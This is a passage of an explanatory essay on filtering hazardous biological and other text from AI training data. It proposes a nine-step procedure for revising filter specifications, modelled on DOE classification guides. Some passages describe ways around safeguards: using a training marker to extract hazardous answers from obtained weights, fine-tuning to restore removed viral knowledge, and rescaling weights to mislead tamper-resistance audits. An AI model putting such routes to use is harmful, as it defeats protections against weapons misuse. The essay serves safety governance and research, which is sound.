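More capable models can make a definition obsolete even if its wording and the science stay the same. A filtering threshold that was strict enough for one model may be too lax for its successor. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Harmless facts scattered over many documents may become hazardous when a model can combine them instead of only repeating them.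 Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

A specification also covers only the threats its writers thought of. Developers can respond faster to new threats with classifiers that check conversations during use. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic paper on such classifiers. The company trains them from a written "constitution" and can adapt them to new threats by updating the text. Unlike a change to a pretraining filter, such an update also protects models already in use.

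The spread of information, by contrast, makes removal less useful. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, gives results for 13 models that anyone can download. On text-only questions about practical virology, the best scored 56.4 per cent and Beam scored 52 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for human experts. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material, and answering them is not the same as doing laboratory work. Still, removing this knowledge from one more model would do little to keep it from anyone who can download the others.

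Standards can weaken if every developer assesses risk by what its model adds to those already available. Reflection AI compared Beam with similar open-weight models in this way and rated its risk as limited. The next developer can compare its model with Beam. After several such releases, models might offer far more help with dangerous work than any developer would have accepted at the start, even though each release added only a little. Developers could track the total change by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point.

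### What developers publish about their filters

By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the results.

Reflection AI's more recent report briefly lists personal data and "not safe for work" content among the things the company filtered, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. The company is much more precise about its tests, giving 24 July 2026 as the release date of the virology questions. A similar date on a filter specification would let outsiders tell whether the filter predated a particular discovery.

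The published experiments identify the source of their definitions, but none seems to set a date for reviewing those definitions. The UK's AI Security Institute helped write *Deep Ignorance*, but no government appears to have published a filter specification, with named authors and a revision date, for weapons-related text.

Developers have one good reason to say little about their filters: a full list of terms and examples could guide readers to dangerous material. EleutherAI's researchers explained in their *Deep Ignorance* blog post that they could be fairly open because their target was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but they still withheld the documents their filter had removed. This concern hardly applies to a filter's version date or error rate.

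Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, built a classifier that looks for nuclear risks in conversations with Anthropic's models. Like a training-data filter, it has to distinguish dangerous material from ordinary discussion. In use, it flagged some harmless conversations about current events. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless.

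Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that artificial examples do not capture. The classifier also caught alarming prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. Staff can find the classifier's successes and mistakes by reviewing flagged conversations while it is in use. If a pretraining filter removes an article about basketball, probably nobody will notice unless someone checks what the filter removed.

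Some researchers have proposed graded access as a compromise between deleting dual-use knowledge and giving it to everyone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and approved users a fully capable one. Both ideas resemble the combination of clearances and "need to know" that protects classified documents, and someone would have to decide whom to trust. The database's advantage is that its owner can revise it without retraining the model. Neither proposal would restrict the biological papers and data, which anyone could still use to train another model.

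### The censorship objection

A filter that can remove virology from training data can also remove history. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who improve such methods are unintentionally building tools for censors. They consider pretraining filters the most expensive of these tools but also the one with the deepest effect, because a model cannot describe an event missing from its training data unless someone supplies the information later.

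According to press reports, Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The country's internet regulator reportedly also requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Researchers have found that Western models also avoid some subjects when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because the available training text already reflects government control.

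A censor does not need research on biological weapons to remove names and dates, because a list of banned words is enough. But Ball and Hackemann point out that trained classifiers can also remove viewpoints and abstract ideas, and that better language models are making such classifiers easier to build. A biologist who has a missing paper can give its text to a filtered model, but someone who has never heard of a censored event would not know to supply anything, and would see no refusal that might arouse suspicion.

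Ball and Hackemann think alignment research prevents serious harm and do not want it to stop. They recommend competition among models, better auditing and public education, and ask researchers to consider how others might misuse their methods. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

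The second condition is a good reason to publish at least the categories that a filter removes. A developer may need to hide the details of a category on biological weapons, but it has no comparable safety reason to hide that it filters political history. If auditors could check the filter against the published list, a company would find it harder to add a political category to a safety filter unnoticed. Publication would not stop a government that censors openly.

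### Marking text instead of deleting it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose leaving hazardous text in the training data and putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company never uses the marker when it serves the public, so the model should refuse hazardous questions from public users.

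The researchers reasoned that a model needs to learn about a dangerous subject to distinguish it from related harmless ones. On their main model, with 14 billion parameters, marking reduced accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, while the average on other subjects fell only from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. When they trained the model to refuse instead, it answered 1.9 per cent of the hazardous questions correctly, but its average on the other subjects fell to 47.9 per cent.

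Marking still made the model too cautious. It refused 30 per cent of ordinary virology questions when it had to write its own answers, compared with 48 per cent after simple refusal training. Lee and colleagues mainly compared marking with methods that change a finished model, so their results do not show whether marking works better than filtering the data from the start.

Their claim that precise refusal requires knowledge seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's results. Models trained without the medical tokens were easier to train to refuse medical questions, and they still answered ordinary questions. But they were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. A model may need little knowledge to recognise a whole subject as unfamiliar, but much more to separate a dangerous question from a harmless one in the same field.

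Marking hazardous text also depends on how hazard is defined. Lee and colleagues gave each sentence a hazard score based on whether it was closer to a group of sentences with "manipulation" keywords or a group with clinical ones. Their threshold marked 40.5 per cent of a collection that experts had already chosen as hazardous. A lower threshold would spread refusals to more harmless questions, and a higher one would leave dangerous sentences unmarked. The keywords can go out of date, as a filter's word list can.

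An outdated mark may be easier to correct than an outdated deletion, because the model has still learned from the text. The researchers applied their method to existing models through further training, so a developer might be able to repeat it with new marks without training a new model from scratch. But the method depends on the company keeping control of the model, because someone who obtained the weights could use the marker to ask for the hazardous answers. Filtering is therefore safer for a model that the public can download.

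## A procedure for revising a filter specification

No developer appears to have published a procedure for revising a filter specification. One can be inferred from DOE's record, but DOE was deciding what to keep secret, and nobody has tested its methods on training data. The closest published comparison may be *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. It covers secrecy about how to build AI systems, not the text that developers remove before training.

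The procedure has nine steps.

| Step | Main choice | Sign that the step is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name an owner | Someone on the developer's staff, or an outside body | Nobody knows who approved the current version |
| 2. Record a reason for every topic | A category label, or a full explanation | Reviewers keep a topic because they cannot tell why it is there |
| 3. Set review dates and triggers | Fixed dates, events, or both | A training run starts with a version that nobody has checked since the last run |
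| 4. Have two groups judge topics separately | Groups with the same expertise, or different expertise | The groups never disagree, or one always gives way |
| 5. Consider changes in both directions | One review, or separate ones for additions and releases | Several versions in a row only add topics |
| 6. Invite outside comment | Publish everything, or a safe summary | Comments arrive after the decisions and change nothing |
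| 7. Update labels, classifier and training text together | A quick fix to the word list, or a full update | The old and new versions remove the same documents |
| 8. Record which version each model used | An internal register, or a public one | Staff cannot list the models that a known mistake affects |
| 9. Audit the results | Random samples, or targeted ones | Users keep finding mistakes that the audits missed |

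The beekeeping filter shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the developer finishes version 1 of the specification on 1 March 2025. Under this version, the filter removes text about handling hives and about bee diseases but keeps recipes that use honey. On 1 September, the developer releases a model trained with this filter. In October, a manufacturer launches a "drawer hive" whose parts have new names, and a mite outbreak leads to many newspaper stories about honey prices. The next training run starts on 1 December.

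### The owner and the reasons

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the head of every agency with access to nuclear secrets to appoint at least one official to manage its programme for those secrets. If the owner of a filter specification worked for the developer, they would know when the next training run starts and might be able to delay it if the filter was not ready, but their employer would also want a capable model.

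*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent Pathogen Data Board to set rules for newly created data on viruses. The proposed board is meant to be a neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. It would be more independent than an employee, but it would not run any company's training schedule. A developer could keep the specification's owner inside the company and let people appeal to someone outside it.

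The owner's first job is to make sure every topic has a reason. The government-wide rule on classification guides, which FindLaw reproduces, requires each guide to identify a contact for questions, give the date of its last review, define precisely what it protects and include a concise reason. However, a reason that only cites a category from the executive order satisfies the rule. A filter specification that gave only "beekeeping" as its reason would meet a similar standard, but a later reviewer wouldn't learn from it why the topic was filtered. Full explanations take experts' time, so the owner might ask for a sentence on the obvious topics and a paragraph on the doubtful ones.

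A good reason also includes what evidence would overturn it. Bloomfield and colleagues do this in their proposal to sort biological data into five levels, from the vast majority, which needs no restriction, to data on viruses more dangerous than known natural ones. They assume that a model needs data on how viruses behave, as well as their genetic sequences, to acquire the most worrying skills. They write that the levels will need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences alone.

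In version 1, the developer removes text on bee diseases because most pages on the subject also explain how to treat a hive. By November, most new pages on the subject are news reports. A reviewer who reads the recorded reason can see at once that the topic should be reconsidered.

### Review dates and the age of a specification

The Department of Defense's manual on classification guides, *DoDM 5200.45* (2013), keeps the usual five-year limit between reviews but requires an earlier review if policy or the programme changes significantly. Five years would be much too long for a developer that trains a new model every year. The most important deadline is the start of a training run, because a revision finished a week later has to wait for the next run. But staff may rush a review to avoid delaying an expensive run. An additional fixed review date, perhaps once a year, gives them a chance to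 consider the specification without that pressure.

Events can prompt a review at any time, but only if someone is looking for them. Much of the relevant science appears in public. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined word searches with a language model to screen about 52,000 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025 for research that people might misuse. A developer could run a similar search every month for subjects its specification does not yet cover.

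The owner should record a review even if it changes nothing. NASA's rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the author of an unchanged guide to note on the official copy that nothing changed, with the date. Without such a note, readers cannot tell whether a specification was reviewed and found correct or was forgotten.

The new hive prompts a review in October, so version 2 can be ready for the December run. If the beekeeping developer relied on annual reviews, it would not reconsider version 1 until March 2026, and the December run would use the old filter.

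Suppose a review takes two months, and training and testing take another six. If something changes just after an annual review, 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 months could pass before the developer releases a model that reflects the change. If the change immediately triggered a review, the delay would fall to eight months, provided that training could start as soon as the review ended.

A specification also continues to age while people use the model. Version 1 is six months old when the first customer tries the model in September 2025. If the developer offers that model for a year, version 1 will be 18 months old by the end, even though the developer will have adopted version 2 long before then.

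OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduced two open-weight models on 5 August 2025. According to the card, OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity text by reusing filters from GPT-4o, which it had released in May 2024. If it reused them unchanged, the filters were almost 15 months old when the new models were released and about 31 months old by December 2026. They will keep aging for as long as copies are in use.

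The filters' age may have caused fewer problems than these figures suggest. A filter can miss a new technique only if the training text describes it, and the models' knowledge ends in June 2024, about a month after GPT-4o came out. But threats and other models kept changing after that date, so a threshold that suited GPT-4o might not have suited models released over a year later. As another safeguard, OpenAI cut several biology datasets in the training data by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

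### Judging the topics

The naval reactor programme had separate teams judge each topic before they compared answers. A developer with only a few dozen topics could do the same with two teams. If both teams have the same expertise, a disagreement probably means the definition is unclear. If their expertise differs, each is more likely to notice a danger or benefit the other has missed. For hazardous biology, one team might consist of biosecurity specialists and the other might include vaccine researchers, who would lose the most from a filter that removed too much.

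Suppose the beekeeping developer consults a group of beekeepers and a group of farm reporters. The beekeepers want to keep removing text about diseases because it tells people how to treat a hive. The reporters want to leave it in the training data because the model lacks information about the outbreak. When the two groups talk, they find they were thinking of different pages. They agree to split the topic, keeping text on how diseases spread and what they cost farmers but removing treatment instructions.

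Other disagreements will last longer. DOE's arrangement with the Department of Defense allowed a single objection to block a release indefinitely. The person who owns the filter specification at a developer should instead decide by a set date and record the losing argument, because it may turn out to be right by the next review.

Precise wording would prevent some disputes. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their own draft levels use the same phrase about what a model might learn. They want later rules to replace it with named virus families, types of data and quantities. Such a list is easier to apply than a general phrase, but it goes out of date faster, so it needs more frequent reviews.

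The groups should consider additions and releases together, as DOE's reviewers did. A team whose only task is to look for new dangers will probably find some every time, and the filter will grow with each version. However, an urgent addition should not wait for an argument about an old topic. The owner could add it at once if both groups then examine it at the next review.

Outsiders should comment before the groups decide, and should have more than the three weeks DOE allowed for comments on its draft. A developer could publish its topics, reasons, review dates and error rates but withhold its word list and examples, which a few trusted outsiders could check. Publishing everything would let more people find mistakes but would expose the dangerous examples.

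Companies may have other reasons for saying little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that secrecy about training data can conceal problems such as the use of unlicensed material. A developer that publishes a summary should also promise to answer comments by a set date. Bloomfield and colleagues want a guaranteed timetable for decisions about researchers' data and a neutral body to hear appeals, because American scientists have waited months for access to genetic data under rules that make appeals difficult or impossible.

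### Putting version 2 into effect

The new wording has no effect until the developer changes the filter. If a developer edits its definition of beekeeping but keeps the old classifier, the filter will still remove news about mites. DOE similarly left approved changes out of its guides.

Adding "drawer hive" to the word list might take an hour, and an urgent addition may need only that change. Splitting the disease topic takes more work because news reports and treatment manuals share many words. Someone has to relabel the examples, retrain the classifier and run it on the training text again.

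Running the filter takes much less effort than getting expert labels. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all their text in about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and their classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training took. They report that the test and document collections behind their definition cost over $200,000 to make.

A newer kind of classifier might save some of that work. OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* describes models that classify content against a written policy supplied with it, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. Running these models on billions of documents would probably be too expensive because they write out their reasoning, but they could relabel a sample or check the documents that a word list has set aside. Experts would still need to check whether the model's labels match their own reading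 of the policy.

Keeping detailed labels would make the next revision easier. The Department of Energy's reviewers wanted authors to mark the sensitivity of each part of a new document, partly so that officials could declassify it more easily later. A developer could likewise store the topic and score of every passage it removes, and then find all the text on bee diseases without searching the whole collection again. The reviewers also cautioned that a set of passages may need more protection than any one of them alone, so the developer should also score whole documents.

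Suppose the developer has gathered 2 million documents for the December run. It applies both versions to the same documents before training.

| Topic | Version 1 removes | Version 2 removes |
|---|---|---|
| Handling ordinary hives | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Handling drawer hives | 0 | 1,500 |
| Treating diseased hives | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Spread and cost of bee diseases | 6,000 | 0 |
| Cooking with honey | 0 | 0 |
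| Total | 40,000 | 35,500 |

The total falls by 4,500, but the revision changes the treatment of 7,500 documents, so a developer that published only the totals would hide much of the change.

The developer should then record which version of the specification it used for each model and each stage of training, since O'Brien and colleagues used different filters in different stages of the same model's training. The register should also cover any filtered dataset that the developer shares. Ball and Hackemann point out that someone who filters public data can influence other models without their developers' knowledge. An internal register is enough for finding the company's own affected models, but a public one would also let those other developers see which version had been applied to the data they used.

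Tests on a finished model cannot replace this record. A model may learn hazardous material slowly even if its developer did not filter that material out. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment on O'Brien and colleagues' models. Rescaling some of the unfiltered model's internal numbers did not change its answers but made it learn more slowly than the filtered model. An auditor who relied on learning speed could therefore have mistaken the unfiltered model for the filtered one.

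### Auditing a release

Before training on the 6,000 documents about the spread and cost of diseases, the developer wants to know whether any of them explain how to treat a hive. An auditor draws 59 at random and finds no such instructions.

If 5 per cent of the documents were hazardous, each draw would have a 95 per cent chance of producing a harmless one. The chance of drawing 59 harmless documents in a row would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.9 per cent, and a larger hazardous share would make that chance smaller. If all 59 documents are harmless, the auditor can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the hazardous share is below 5 per cent. With 58 documents the chance would be 5.1 per cent, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports this conclusion.

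This is a weak guarantee for a dangerous subject, since 5 per cent of 6,000 documents is 300. To show that the share is below 1 per cent, the auditor would need to sample 299 documents and find no hazardous ones. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent in a very large collection, the auditor would need a clean sample of nearly 3,000. With only 6,000 documents, it might be simpler to read them all.

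The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every hazardous document. If they miss one in five, a clean sample of 59 shows only that the share is below 6.25 per cent. The developer can test the auditors by secretly adding some known treatment manuals to the sample.

A developer that dislikes the result must not keep drawing new samples until one is clean, because a collection that is 5 per cent hazardous has about a 39 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten samples of 59 documents. One hazardous document does not prove that the release is a mistake. Even if only 1 per cent of the collection were hazardous, a sample of 59 would contain at least one hazardous document about 45 per cent of the time. The auditor should find out why the document got through. If it is a treatment manual with a newspaper's headline, the developer may need to correct the classifier without changing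 how the specification treats the topic.

Random samples are much less useful for finding hazardous text that the filter has missed. Version 1 would keep 1,960,000 documents, including the 1,500 about drawer hives. A random sample of 59 would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. DOE found far more mistakes per page when it concentrated on risky collections, and a developer could do the same by searching recent beekeeping magazines. The developer would still need some random samples, because a targeted search finds only the kinds of mistake somebody has thought of.

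### Which mistakes are harder to undo

For an open-weight model, wrongly including text is usually harder to undo than wrongly removing it. The developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. If the filter removed too much, the developer can publish an improved model, or users can train their own copies on the missing text.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a case involving Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Some of the developers later trained it further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. The experiment suggests that developers can add back data they didn't need to remove, but it also shows that other people can restore data that should have stayed out.

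The amount of training needed for such repairs varies. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less further training, as a proportion of their original training, to catch up with unfiltered ones. *DETER* (2026) investigates using hazardous text during pretraining to make the subject harder to learn later. If a developer applied this method to a topic it should have kept, restoring that topic would also be harder.

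A company that hosts a model on its own servers can correct both mistakes more easily. If it has included hazardous text, it can withdraw the model or block certain answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting answers into categories and checking whether the user has the credentials for each one, such as an institutional affiliation. These measures can't undo help that the model has already given. If the company has removed too much, it can let the model search the missing documents.

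Noticing an unnecessary removal may be the harder problem with a hosted model. When a model gives a vague answer about mites because its developer removed the relevant articles, the user may assume that nothing more is known.

A developer might therefore remove a doubtful topic from an open-weight model but keep it in a hosted one with access controls. DOE's reviewers similarly recommended that each site set its own classification levels for security information according to its risks. Filtering the two models differently would require two versions of the training data and two expensive training runs, so it makes sense mainly for a company that already trains separate models.

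### Limits of the comparison

DOE's guides protect information that the government largely controls, whereas filters often remove text that anyone can read. DOE could ask whether secrecy would keep a fact from an adversary. A developer usually knows that filtering won't, so it has to ask whether removing the text would make a model much less helpful to someone who could find the original paper. Removing a simple fact may make little difference. But when a subject is scattered across thousands of technical papers, a model that has learned all of them might save that person years of study.

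Controls on new data would resemble classification more closely than a filter does. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict the most dangerous pathogen data before they become generally available, while giving approved researchers access. They would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that scientists could share results quickly. A filter is too slow for this, because even if a developer stopped filtering a topic on the first day of an outbreak, its next model might arrive after the outbreak had ended.

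A revised filter has no effect until developers do more training, whereas DOE could apply a revised guide to the next document. Developers therefore have more reason than DOE had to look ahead, for example by asking what a model will be able to do in its last month of use as well as its first.

A developer's staff also have different incentives from DOE's insiders. Critics of the Review feared that insiders would keep too much secret. A developer's staff may remove too little, since removing text can make a model less useful and customers will compare it with its rivals. They may also remove too much if they are worried about bad publicity. Outside reviewers are useful in either case, but a developer should not choose only people who want more openness, even though DOE's critics might have advised doing so.

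Finally, DOE could set one policy for nuclear secrets across the government, though it needed the Department of Defense's agreement for some of them. No comparable authority decides what AI developers remove from their training data, so a company could follow all nine steps and a competitor could still train on everything the company removed.
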